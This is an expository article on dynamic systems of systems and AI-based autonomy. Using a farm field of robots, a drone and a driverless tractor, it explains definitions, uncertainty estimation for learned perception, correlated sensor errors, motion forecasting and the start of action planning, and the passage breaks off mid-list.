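# AI-based autonomy in systems of systems and why its behaviour is hard to explain in advance

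## What a dynamic system of systems is

A system of systems is a group of independently run and managed systems that together produce something none of them produces alone. In the Internet, the usual example, separately owned networks exchange data through shared protocols, and no central body commands them. Engineers also apply the term to air defence networks, road traffic, and hospitals where equipment from different suppliers has to work together around one patient. The members are called *constituent systems*. A *dynamic* system of systems (dynaSoS) adapts to the current situation, largely using data and artificial intelligence (AI). People build such systems for this adaptation, but it often prevents designers from predicting what the system will do.

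Machines working in a vegetable field can form a dynamic system of systems, or dynaSoS. In one imaginary field, small robots pull weeds along the rows while a drone photographs the crop and maps where the weeds are thickest. A driverless tractor tows a sprayer, and an irrigation system opens and closes its valves according to soil moisture. The machines come from four makers and exchange messages, but each maker built its product to be useful without the other three. Two farm workers are mending a pipe at the edge of the field, and a footpath crosses the far corner. The example is similar to the farm scenarios of DynaSoS, the German research project that the term comes from.

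### Maier's characteristics

The plain definition is too broad. It also covers a personal computer, whose parts (a disk drive, a monitor, a processor) each count as a system and together do what none does alone. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) used this example to show that the term, taken literally, doesn't distinguish systems of systems from other systems, and proposed two tests to fix this.

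*Operational independence* means that the members can still do useful work if the system is taken apart. In an air defence network, radars, missile batteries and command posts normally fight together, but the fallback modes go down to a single gunner with binoculars. A tractor that loses its data link can still pull a trailer, and the robots can weed without the drone's map, though more slowly.

*Managerial independence* means that the members actually run separately, rather than merely being able to. Different owners buy and maintain them and use them for their own purposes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the Internet's standards body, writes protocols but cannot make anyone adopt them. On the field, the drone might belong to a contractor who surveys other farms in the afternoon, and the maker of the irrigation system might send out software updates on a schedule that suits its business.

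Maier wanted a system of systems to meet both tests, and the International Space Station shows why. National space agencies developed its modules with considerable independence, but most modules can do little alone, and the station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit. NASA could neither make the Russian agency deliver that component on time nor fly the station without it.

Three further characteristics usually appear beside these two, and Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, define all five:

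- *Evolutionary development*: the system is never finished, because its owners keep adding, removing and changing functions. The Internet began as a US defence project for sharing computers and grew out of central control over the years.
- *Geographic distribution*: the members stand so far apart that they can often exchange only information, and no large amounts of material or energy. A city's traffic control centres and the cars they advise are a case.
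- *Emergent behaviour*: the whole does things that no member does. The World Wide Web's planners meant it for exchanging scientific data, and its users turned it to trade, politics and crime.

Sage and Cuppan credit the five characteristics to Maier's 1998 article, as many later writers do, but *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* traces the list to a 1996 conference paper. In the 1998 article, Maier accepted only the two kinds of independence as criteria. He argued against geographic distribution because an air defence system under a single command poses much the same design problem whether it fits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, in the profession's online reference work, SEBoK, keeps all five as "characteristics (not criteria)" and uses the two kinds of independence to decide what qualifies. Sage and Cuppan require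 "all or a majority" of the five. The choice of test determines whether a swarm of weeding robots from a single factory counts as a system of systems.

Systems of systems also vary in how much central control they have, and SEBoK distinguishes four types. In a *directed* system of systems, the members normally serve a centrally managed purpose. An *acknowledged* one has a manager and a budget, but the members keep their own owners and goals and change only by agreement. In a *collaborative* one, the members cooperate more or less voluntarily, and a *virtual* one has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. If the farmer's software schedules every machine, the field comes close to the directed type. If the machines only announce their positions and keep out of each other's way, it is collaborative. Maier warned against mistaking a collaborative system for a directed one, as a farmer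 does who buys machines from four brands and expects them to work as one. Builders who make this mistake have less control than they believe, and they count on cooperation between organisations that does not reliably happen.

### What DynaSoS added

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Kaiserslautern ran DynaSoS, funded by the German research ministry, to collect and sort the open research problems in dynamic systems of systems. The researchers started without a definition of such a system, and they acknowledge in *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”* (2024) that the results may reflect the opinions of whoever takes part. To reduce this risk, they held interviews of about an hour with 103 people from 83 organisations in seven countries, including ten people from farming. They also searched a literature database for papers from the previous ten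 years on challenges in such systems. They kept 91 of the 160 results and extracted 241 challenges, which they sorted into 58 groups. They then held workshops, six of which included outside participants, 17 in total.

In the project's earlier report, *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems*, Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues count 97 interviewees, also from 83 organisations. The difference is unimportant and comes entirely from the group on cities and regions, which has 17 people in the earlier count and 23 in the later one.

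The choice of participants and papers matters more. Of the 83 organisations, 72 were German, and the invitations went out through the institute's own network of partners. The researchers deliberately excluded primary papers presenting solutions and evaluations, so the 241 challenges record what the writers of surveys and research agendas consider difficult. They do not show how often working systems fail or how many of the difficulties have already been solved.

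Six characteristics came out of this material. Four restate Maier's five under names that existing research communities recognise: heterogeneous open systems (which covers both kinds of independence), continuously improved systems, complex systems and distributed systems. The two additions are data intensity and the AI-based autonomy of the constituent systems.

The researchers take their definition of data intensity from the software writer Martin Kleppmann, who calls an application data-intensive if its main difficulty is the amount, complexity or rate of change of its data rather than processor time. For example, the goal in the crop-protection scenario of Adler and colleagues is to treat every plant in a field individually. This requires farm records, sensors, vehicles and weather services to exchange reliable, detailed and timely data. Mismatched interfaces still prevented this when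 Adler and colleagues wrote.

"Dynamic" covers several kinds of change, so it is not a seventh characteristic. In every system of systems, with or without AI, members join and leave and owners update their software. According to the project, the new part is that the system adjusts to the current situation, often with more information to process in a short time than people could handle.

The project also sorts these systems by scope, which covers how far they spread, whether their members are themselves dynamic systems of systems, and whether they stay within one sector.

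| Scope | What it takes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small, vertical, atomic | A few machines with a task in one sector; no member is itself a dynamic system of systems | Robots that weed a field together |
| Vertical, hierarchical | Many systems in one sector, some with members of their own | A shared agricultural data space whose information guides weeding and irrigation robots |
| Horizontal, hierarchical | Systems from several sectors | A city that coordinates its energy, water and transport; a global food supply chain |
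| Large, holistic | Technical, ecological, social and political systems together, up to the whole planet | Work towards the United Nations' sustainability goals |

The hard problems are mostly political and economic at the top of this scale and technical at the bottom, where the definition also becomes harder to apply. *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* acknowledges that a robot swarm developed from scratch by one manufacturer may have neither managerial independence nor evolutionary development. Without them, the swarm is not a system of systems by Maier's tests. It still qualifies under Sage and Cuppan's majority rule, with three out of five criteria, but only if a single field counts as geographic distribution.

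*Vision and Outlook on Systems-of-Systems in the High-Tech Equipment Industry* (Lukkien and Tretmans, 2025) applies the characteristics less strictly, treating them as matters of degree from 0 to 100 per cent. A machine on a production line can remain a constituent system even if the line's owner takes over part of its management. For Lukkien and Tretmans, the useful question is whether systems-of-systems concepts and techniques help with the case at hand. That seems right for the single-factory swarm, but the field with four makers doesn't need this leniency because it already passes Maier's tests.

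### Autonomy and context

The project's researchers distinguish three ideas in the word "autonomy". One is that no human operator controls the machine. Nobody steers the weeding robot, so it has to sense its surroundings, interpret them, perhaps anticipate what comes next, and decide and act. Adler and colleagues include both systems with no supervisor and systems with a human partly in the loop, such as a farmer who watches six robots on a tablet and can stop them.

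Another idea is situation-specific behaviour. For example, the robot slows down on wet soil and skips a row where someone is kneeling. The researchers also describe the "self" of an autonomous system, by which they mean that its behaviour comes from learning or other techniques that make it hard to predict, rather than from a few simple rules that a person could grasp. Adler and colleagues conclude that designers "can often not explain upfront" what such a system will do in a given situation, and name the use of AI as a typical reason for this "black-box behavior".

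A system can fit some of these ideas and not others. An irrigation valve on a timer runs without an operator but does not respond to its situation. If it also has a moisture sensor and a threshold, its behaviour becomes situation-specific, yet anyone can read the rule in the manual. Only the notion of a "self" involves learning and the difficulty of explanation, and it has the least evidence behind it. Adler and colleagues offer no experiment to support the sentence about designers and do not report how many of their interviewees would agree with it, so "often" is an expert judgement. Whether the property distinguishes these systems from conventional automation is a separate question.

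The standard definition of context comes from research on mobile computing. In *Understanding and Using Context*, Dey (2001) defined it as any information that helps to "characterise the situation of an entity". An entity is any person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. Dey tests the definition on an indoor electronic tour guide. The presence of companions counts as context because a group may want to see different things from a lone visitor, but the weather does not because rain outside doesn't affect the tour.

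Dey's definition was meant for software that serves a user, but a weeding robot works without a user beside it. The definition still applies if the task replaces the user. Context is then any information that characterises the situation of something relevant to the task, and a *contextual element* is a single item of that information. The walkers on the footpath are a contextual element for the tractor. Wind is one for the drone and the sprayer, but it hardly affects a robot pulling weeds.

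Earlier writers had defined context by listing its parts, such as location, companions and nearby resources. Dey rejected this approach because what matters changes from one situation to the next. An engineer can use Dey's definition to check whether an item belongs to the context, but the definition doesn't provide a complete list of items to check.

### What "black box" can mean

In engineering, a black box is something whose inputs and outputs we can observe but whose internal rule we cannot see. In discussions of AI, the term now covers three separate problems.

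A known hazard of systems of systems, according to SEBoK, is that the whole may behave unpredictably even when engineers understand each member well. Suppose that the robots avoid wet soil, the irrigation system waters the driest strip, and the tractor takes whichever lane is free. All three rules are known and simple, but which strip still has weeds at noon depends on the order of events, which in turn depends on the wind, the state of the batteries, and when somebody stepped off the footpath.

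A system can also behave regularly even when its rule is unreadable. A weed detector that learned from photographs holds its rule as a very large set of numbers, and its designers cannot read a criterion for "thistle" off them as they could from program code. The detector may still label thistles correctly day after day, so that anyone who has watched it for a week can predict what it will do with the next one. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect even without any learning, since the drone's maker may understand its rule perfectly while nobody else on the field has access to it. *Defining and Researching “Dynamic Systems of Systems”* expects constituent systems to connect through interface specifications because the details of each "are not or cannot be known in advance" by the others.

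The remaining problem is that some requirements were never specified. Suppose a valve opens while a robot is waiting next to a worker who is kneeling in the row. The robot's maker wrote requirements for the robot and the irrigation company wrote them for the valves, but nobody wrote any for the field as a whole, so nobody specified whether the robot should back away, stay put or sound a signal. An engineer with access to the code might be able to predict what the robot will do, but would have no standard for judging whether it was right. Systems of systems are prone to such gaps because they often lack an authority at the top and, according to SEBoK, the needs of the whole may conflict with the requirements of the members. Dey saw a smaller version of the problem in software for individual users, where designers "will obviously not think of everything".

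The statement that designers cannot explain upfront what a system will do applies to all three troubles. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the use of AI, which best explains the unreadable rule. If the four makers replaced every learned component with hand-written rules, engineers could read what each machine does. But they might still fail to predict the state of the field at noon, and the kneeling worker would still be missing from everyone's requirements.

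## How a constituent system senses its situation and anticipates the next one

Two people are mending a pipe ahead of the driverless tractor in the vegetable field. The tractor's sensors deliver only pixel values, laser echoes and radio echoes, and its software has to work out from these that there are two people, how far away they are and whether they are moving. The result is a *situation model*, a description of the surroundings that the software keeps up to date while the tractor drives.

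A self-driving car has to interpret data from several kinds of sensor and use them to build a faithful model of its environment. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, calls the first task perception and the second reflection. The paper compares five machines, from a thermostat to a self-driving car. The thermostat needs no such model, and Sifakis does not count it as autonomous, partly because a room temperature needs no interpretation. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, divide the work at a similar point. Perception writes a "context model", and a separate function reads it and draws up a plan. In such a design the planning software relies almost entirely on the model, so a rule about keeping clear of workers cannot protect a worker who is missing from it.

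Most measurements of these steps come from cars. A crop that hides a kneeling person up to the shoulders may well produce worse numbers.

### From raw data to a list of objects

A camera's lens projects the scene onto a chip, and a processor turns the chip's readings into a colour picture. The picture has enough detail to tell a worker's jacket from a crate, but the distance to either is lost, and software can only estimate it from geometry.

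LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An echo from a worker 20 metres away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. The output is a three-dimensional cloud of points without colour. The points become sparser with distance, so a person far away appears as only a handful of them. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and it also measures speed. It works in the dark and in most weather, but its signals can bounce off several surfaces in turn and cause it to detect objects that do not exist.

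Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Some faults are hard to notice because every sensor still delivers plausible data. If the LiDAR data lag a tenth of a second behind the camera while a tractor drives at three metres a second, the two sensors' positions for the same worker differ by 30 centimetres. Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 routines that insert such faults into recorded data, because the public datasets of difficult driving mostly cover bad weather and seldom include failing hardware or poor calibration. A designer who tests on those datasets therefore learns little about how a system handles hardware and calibration faults.

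*Detection* identifies objects in the data. A neural network takes a picture or a point cloud and returns boxes, each with a class such as "person", a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A high threshold removes false detections, but it also removes correct detections of people half hidden by leaves. Later steps receive no information about discarded boxes or about anything for which the network has no class. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, point out that the scores many learned models give are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be too confident, because they are derived from the same data used to train the model.

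*Tracking* links the boxes from one moment to the next. The tracker extrapolates where each known object should be now, matches the new boxes to those positions, and corrects its estimates. This gives speed and direction, which a single picture cannot show. The tracker also discards the other possible matches. If the two workers pass each other and the tracker swaps them, it assigns the walking worker's speed to the one who has just knelt down, and later steps often have no record that the match was doubtful.

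Trackers can also discard the detector's confidence scores. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) examines a system that warns pilots about to land if a vehicle may be on the runway. The objects are so far away that it is often unclear whether they exist. One version of the tracker uses the series of confidence scores to compute the probability that an object is there, and another ignores them. *UTrack* (2024) passed the detector's uncertainty about each box into the matching step of several simple trackers and found noticeable gains, so a chain that passes on only the boxes loses useful information.

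*Fusion* combines data from the sensors, either inside one network or by comparing finished lists of objects. The tractor gains colour from one sensor and distance from another, but it can lose the record of which sensor contributed what. In a fused network, learned weights determine how much each sensor counts at each location. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) note in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that nobody can query those weights before deployment. According to Possenti and colleagues, fusion can also hide a failing sensor without identifying it.

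A detector that combines several sensors may rely on one of them far more than its designer expects. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested two such detectors, BEVFusion and TransFusion, with LiDAR data missing and the cameras still working. Their mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, dropped by 89 and 95 per cent. The cameras were therefore not an adequate backup for LiDAR in either detector.

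### Three reasons why a learned component errs

A detector is a *data-driven component*, meaning that engineers derived its function from examples instead of writing it as rules. No one can guarantee that it is right every time, so the system needs a current estimate of how likely the detector is to be wrong. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute that ran DynaSoS trace this uncertainty to three sources.

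*Model fit* covers the limits of the learned model. For example, if the training pictures included few kneeling people, the detector may miss some of them even in perfect light. Engineers measure model fit with an ordinary test, which gives one average error rate.

*Input quality* covers whatever makes the current data worse, such as dew on the lens or a low sun. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) describes it as the difference between the uncertainty that model fit explains and the uncertainty engineers observe in a test situation.

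*Scope compliance* concerns whether a system is used outside the conditions its designers had in mind. If the farmer drives the tractor into a neighbour's orchard, the error rate from the vegetable field no longer applies, even if the picture is clear. Better training reduces the first kind of error, and a lens wiper reduces the second. Detecting that the machine has left its intended scope requires checking where and how people use it.

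### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An *uncertainty wrapper* estimates during operation how likely it is that the component's current output is wrong. It treats the component as a black box and puts a second, readable model beside it. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the method and apply it to a pedestrian detector. The steps are these:

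1. Engineers list factors that could spoil the input, such as rain, darkness, distance or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one during operation. A rain sensor will do for rain.
2. They run the detector on data for which they know the right answers, and record the factors and whether the detector was right.
3. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. Each fork asks a simple question, such as whether the distance exceeds 15 metres, and each end point, or leaf, collects cases with similar error rates.
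4. On fresh data that represent the intended use, the engineers count the errors in each leaf. From the count they compute an upper limit for the error rate that holds with a chosen confidence, for example 99.9 per cent.
5. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the tree to a leaf and reads off the limit. A separate scope model checks, say, the GPS position against the permitted area, and the wrapper combines the two results.

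The limit in step 4 depends on how many cases a leaf holds. Suppose a leaf contains 200 independent test pictures and the detector got all of them right. Its true error rate could still be 3.4 per cent, because a detector with that error rate would get all 200 right about once in a thousand tries (0.966^200 ≈ 0.001). Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 0.72 per cent at the same confidence takes about 960 pictures without an error.

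People can read the tree, so a farm engineer could object that it ignores dust. However, its estimates can jump abruptly. People at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may fall into different leaves with very different estimates. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. All of them softened the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and took more computing. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising.

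*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on traffic signs. The study used 1,307 series of pictures, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added nine kinds of defect, including rain, haze, darkness and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street locations. The network misread 7.89 per cent of the pictures when it judged each one individually. A majority vote over the pictures so far cut the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth picture.

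The vote then needed its own uncertainty estimate. Groß and colleagues tested simple rules for combining the estimates from successive pictures, and compared them with a wrapper that also uses the history, such as how many earlier pictures agree with the current vote. They scored each method with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of that score that comes from understating the error rate.

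| Rule for the uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single picture, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote; multiply the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote; take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote; take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote; wrapper that uses the history | 0.0356 | 0 |

This wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72 per cent in 65.9 per cent of cases, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Multiplying the uncertainties gives about the same Brier score as taking the lowest one, but its overconfidence is about thirty times higher. Multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent, but a steamed-up lens can cause errors in several consecutive images.

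The researchers tested the guarantee only on pictures within the intended scope and left out the scope model. Jöckel and colleagues did the same when they applied wrappers to blood cells from 100 donors. Their best variant lowered the Brier score for one cell type from 0.00311 to 0.00279. Neither study therefore measured how well a wrapper would notice the tractor in the orchard. The defects in the traffic-sign study were artificial, and its calibration pictures came from 392 filmed approaches, each reused 28 times with different conditions, so there were far fewer separate cases than pictures.

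Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their outputs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for LiDAR with networks of identical design that started training from different random numbers. One of its indicators is one minus the average overlap between the boxes the networks draw around an object. If three boxes overlap pairwise by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.2. The system accepts a detection if this value is below a threshold.

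Estimating uncertainty by comparing the boxes that several networks draw works as long as the networks make different mistakes. If all of them draw the same box around a scarecrow and label it a person, the uncertainty is close to zero and the system accepts a false detection. A person whom all of them miss gets no uncertainty value, because the method needs boxes from at least three networks.

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* explains that engineers can check error estimates only by comparing them with actual errors over many cases. If a wrapper gives an error probability of 2 per cent and the detector then errs, the estimate may still have been right, since the detector should err in 2 of every 100 such cases.

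### When two sensors miss the same person

Suppose the tractor's camera and its LiDAR each miss a person 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss in 1 case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If their errors always coincide, both miss in 1 case in 100, and the second sensor adds nothing. The individual miss rates are the same in both calculations, so a designer cannot work out from them alone how safe the pair is.

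Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the formula for the cases in between. If *p* is the miss rate of each sensor and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is nearly *p*² + *ρp*. Because *p*² is tiny, even a weak correlation soon dominates. With *p* = 0.01 the results are:

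| Correlation between errors | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.16 | about 1 in 600 |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 165 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.74, near the bottom of this table. Giving the two networks different architectures hardly changed the correlations. Separate training data helped more, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. A special training objective reduced the average correlation to zero but made the networks worse at the task.

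These were toy problems, and both networks received the same picture, so real cameras and LiDARs should fail together less often. Cao and colleagues still found that a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector missed the same pedestrians more often than they would by chance. The researchers ran both detectors over 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which objects each one found. The camera detector missed 57.9 per cent of pedestrians and the LiDAR detector missed 50.8 per cent. Both missed 37.1 per cent, compared with the 29.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

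The miss rates are so high because the count includes every labelled pedestrian, even distant ones. Distance makes detection harder for both sensors at once, which alone produces some correlation. Among objects of all kinds within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent, the LiDAR detector 15.6 per cent, and both together 5.2 per cent. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 2.9 per cent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Real sensors share far fewer errors than the toy networks, but nearly twice as many as they would if their errors were independent. We cannot tell from these data whether the same correlation would hold for a better pair of detectors that miss only 1 per cent.

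As a remedy, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate channels that can each run the vehicle if another fails, rather than one channel that merges camera, radar and LiDAR. This protects against mud on the camera lens and against a fused network that depends too heavily on its LiDAR, but not against causes of failure that the channels share, such as fog or a dense row of beans. Cao and colleagues used separate detectors, but the detectors' misses still coincided too often. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between misses is low takes about as much test data as testing the whole system without relying on redundancy.

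Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can make a system too cautious rather than overconfident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) describes a system that keeps a set of possible states of the scene, large enough to contain the true state with a required probability. When the researchers introduced correlated errors while the software still assumed independence, the stated probability stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the actual one, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. This software combined readings of different features of a scene, whereas the traffic-sign experiment counted repeated looks at one sign as fresh evidence. In a field, a tractor with an oversized set would often stop because it could not rule out a person, while an overconfident tractor would keep driving.

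### Anticipating what the neighbours will do

The tractor needs time to stop, so it has to predict where the objects around it will move. *Motion forecasting* takes the recent tracks of these objects, usually with a map, and returns several possible paths for each one over the next few seconds. For example, the worker at the end of the pipe might stay there, step back into the lane or walk off to fetch a tool. A single average path would match none of these.

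Predicting several possible paths is hard to learn from recordings because, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mode-as-Sequence*, each recorded scene contains only the one future that happened. Networks trained on such data tend to produce near-copies of one path and rank them poorly. Zhou and colleagues' network generates the paths in order, conditioning each on the earlier ones so that later paths cover different possibilities.

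The method was tested on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains city traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) gives its size as 103,354 episodes of 20 seconds. With six predicted paths per road user, the miss rate was 12 per cent, meaning that in about one case in eight, none of the six came close enough to what the road user did. The miss rate was 8 per cent for pedestrians and 17 per cent for cyclists. On average, the best of the six paths lay 0.57 metres from the real one. On Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with 250,000 scenarios, the miss rate was 14 per cent.

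These figures score only the closest of six predicted paths, which the evaluator picks afterwards, whereas the tractor has to act before it is clear which of the six is right. Zhou and colleagues note that planning software in industry often uses no more than three paths. With three, their method's miss rate on the Waymo validation data rose from 12 to 20 per cent.

#### Separate and joint forecasts

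The simplest approach forecasts each neighbour separately. Suppose a worker and a weeding robot are heading for the same gap between two rows, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts give each a 50 per cent chance of entering the gap now. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that both enter at once. In reality one nearly always waits, so the true chance is close to zero, and the separate forecasts predict far too many collisions.

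A *joint* forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of neighbours' paths, which is difficult because there are so many. Four neighbours with six likely paths each have 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 joint futures. Many are absurd, but the software still has to find the few that matter.

Results are correspondingly weaker. In Waymo's 2025 challenge on interacting road users, the winning entry, by Zhou and colleagues, returned six joint futures per scene and had a miss rate of 38 per cent. On the leaderboard they reproduce, the next best entry had a miss rate of 42 per cent and a simple baseline 78 per cent. Part of the gap from the 12 per cent for single road users arises because a system that independently misses each of two people 12 per cent of the time will get at least one of them wrong in 23 per cent of scenes. The rest is probably because interacting road users are harder to forecast and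 one joint future has to fit all of them at once.

#### Forecasts that depend on the tractor's own move

The worker may step aside because the tractor is approaching. A forecast that ignores this treats the worker's path as unaffected by the tractor. A *conditional* forecast predicts what the neighbours will do if the tractor continues and what they will do if it stops. *PV-WM* (2026) describes several ways to build one. M2I, for example, first forecasts the movement of the road user who influences the other, then forecasts the other's reaction. Conditional forecasts multiply the work again, because five possible moves for the tractor turn the 1,296 joint futures into 6,480.

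Recordings contain only the reaction to the move the vehicle actually made, not the reactions to moves it might have made. Many tests have the same gap. In the closed-loop evaluation of *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, the vehicle under test plans and drives step by step, while all the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever it does. Such a test can show that a planner avoids traffic, but not whether it anticipates how people respond to it.

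A *learned world model* is meant to fill this gap by simulating the whole scene. It predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action, then repeats the process from the predicted state. *PV-WM* does this for pedestrians and vehicles on a shared timeline. It also represents pedestrians' body posture, whereas earlier multi-agent forecasters reduced each pedestrian to a single moving object. On the field, posture matters because a kneeling worker cannot get out of the way as quickly as a standing one.

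The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated road users are. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), each entrant simulates 32 futures per scene, and the evaluator computes how probable the recorded future is under the distribution of those simulations. The final score, from 0 to 1, combines three groups of measures: speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and position relative to the road. Collisions and departures from the road usually count double, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains.

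| Simulator | Test | Realism score | Distance of the best simulated path from the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 2025 | 0.7855 | 1.30 m |
| TrajTok | 2025 | 0.7852 | 1.32 m |
| VBD | 2025 | 0.7200 | 1.47 m |
| CNeVA | 2025 | 0.7145 | 1.80 m |
| SUMO | 2024 | 0.653 | not listed here |

The 2025 figures come from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), which introduced CNeVA. The score for SUMO, an older traffic simulator that uses explicit driving models instead of learned behaviour, comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The comparison with SUMO is approximate because the test changed between the two years. *RLFTSim* (2026) notes that earlier versions did not score traffic-light violations.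 Even so, learned behaviour beats explicit driving models by less than one might expect.

SMART-R1 reproduces where people drive better than how they brake and accelerate, scoring 0.92 for position on the road, 0.81 for interaction and 0.49 for speeds and accelerations. Errors also build up as a simulation runs. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* attributes much of CNeVA's deficit to collisions and vehicles leaving the road, which is consistent with small errors accumulating over eight seconds.

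A simulator with a high realism score may still drive badly. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with simulated drivers that learned mainly by practising against each other. The SMART version had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but the worse collision rate. A high score is also weaker evidence when researchers use it as the training reward, as in *RLFTSim*.

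### What a designer can say beforehand

Sifakis distinguishes the knowledge that designers give a machine from the knowledge it produces while running. The designers' knowledge includes maps, a list of relevant object types, and the ways each type can behave. A designer can therefore say what the tractor's situation model can contain: people, vehicles and robots, each with a position, a speed and, say, six possible paths. A hose lying across the lane may not match any type on the list, in which case the model can represent it only as an unnamed obstacle, if at all.

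A designer can also give error rates if they specify the conditions. For example, a wrapper might support the claim, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the detector errs in at most 2 cases in 100 within 15 metres in dry weather and daylight. This rate is useful for choosing a safe speed or deciding when the tractor should slow down, but it describes many cases together and does not identify which ones will be wrong.

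The designer cannot say in advance that the model will contain the worker kneeling by the pipe tomorrow at 10.40. This is true even if the software is fully deterministic, so that the same sensor data always give the same model. A prediction has to describe the situation in words, such as "a kneeling worker in low sun", but the detector works on pixels. Thousands of different pictures fit that description, and some may score just above the detection threshold and others just below it. An engineer cannot read the detector's learned rule to find out which features of the scene determine the result, and adding more detail to the description soon leads to more situations than anyone can list.

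The forecasts are even less certain than the situation model, because they are based on it and also depend on what other people choose to do. A designer can set how many possible paths the software predicts and how many seconds ahead they extend, and can measure how often none of them matches the path taken. The designer has the least evidence about how the worker will respond to the tractor, because that response depends on a move the tractor has not yet made.

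The conditional error rates apply only to one version of the detector and one set of sensors. When a maker releases a new version, the engineers have to repeat the calibration before they can rely on the old limits again. On a field with machines from four makers, the tractor may also use the drone's map, whose errors the tractor's maker has never measured.

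## How it chooses an action without a human operator

Many times a second, the tractor's software has to turn the situation model and the forecasts into a speed and a steering angle. Engineers can write rules for this, have the software search for the action that scores best, or train a *policy*, which is a function that takes in a situation and returns an action. They can also train one network that replaces the whole chain from camera to steering. Many machines combine these methods. For example, a tractor might follow a learned path while a written rule can trigger the brakes.

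### Written rules

A rule-based controller holds a list of conditions and actions in order of priority. Several times a second, it goes down the list and carries out the first action whose condition is true. The tractor's list might be: if a person is within five metres, stop; if the tank is empty, drive to the yard; otherwise, follow the row.

Rules work best where designers can foresee every interaction between a machine and its surroundings. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a controller for such a setting *static* and gives thermostats, lifts and flight controllers as examples. The drone over the vegetable field probably has a flight controller to hold it level in a gust. But the paper classes drones as a whole among the *dynamic* controllers, which adapt to what others do. In chess, for example, nobody can write down a reply to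 every possible game, so a program has to work out its moves as it plays.

Engineers can read every line of a rule-based controller, but may still be unable to follow it if it has many rules. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque *in practice* if people could understand it in principle but cannot because of, for instance, its size. Twenty yes-or-no conditions already allow 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can check but a team could not check by hand.

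### Search over a cost function

A planner that searches works from a price list instead of a list of rules. The steps are these:

1. The software generates candidate actions, for example 35 combinations of five speeds and seven steering angles.
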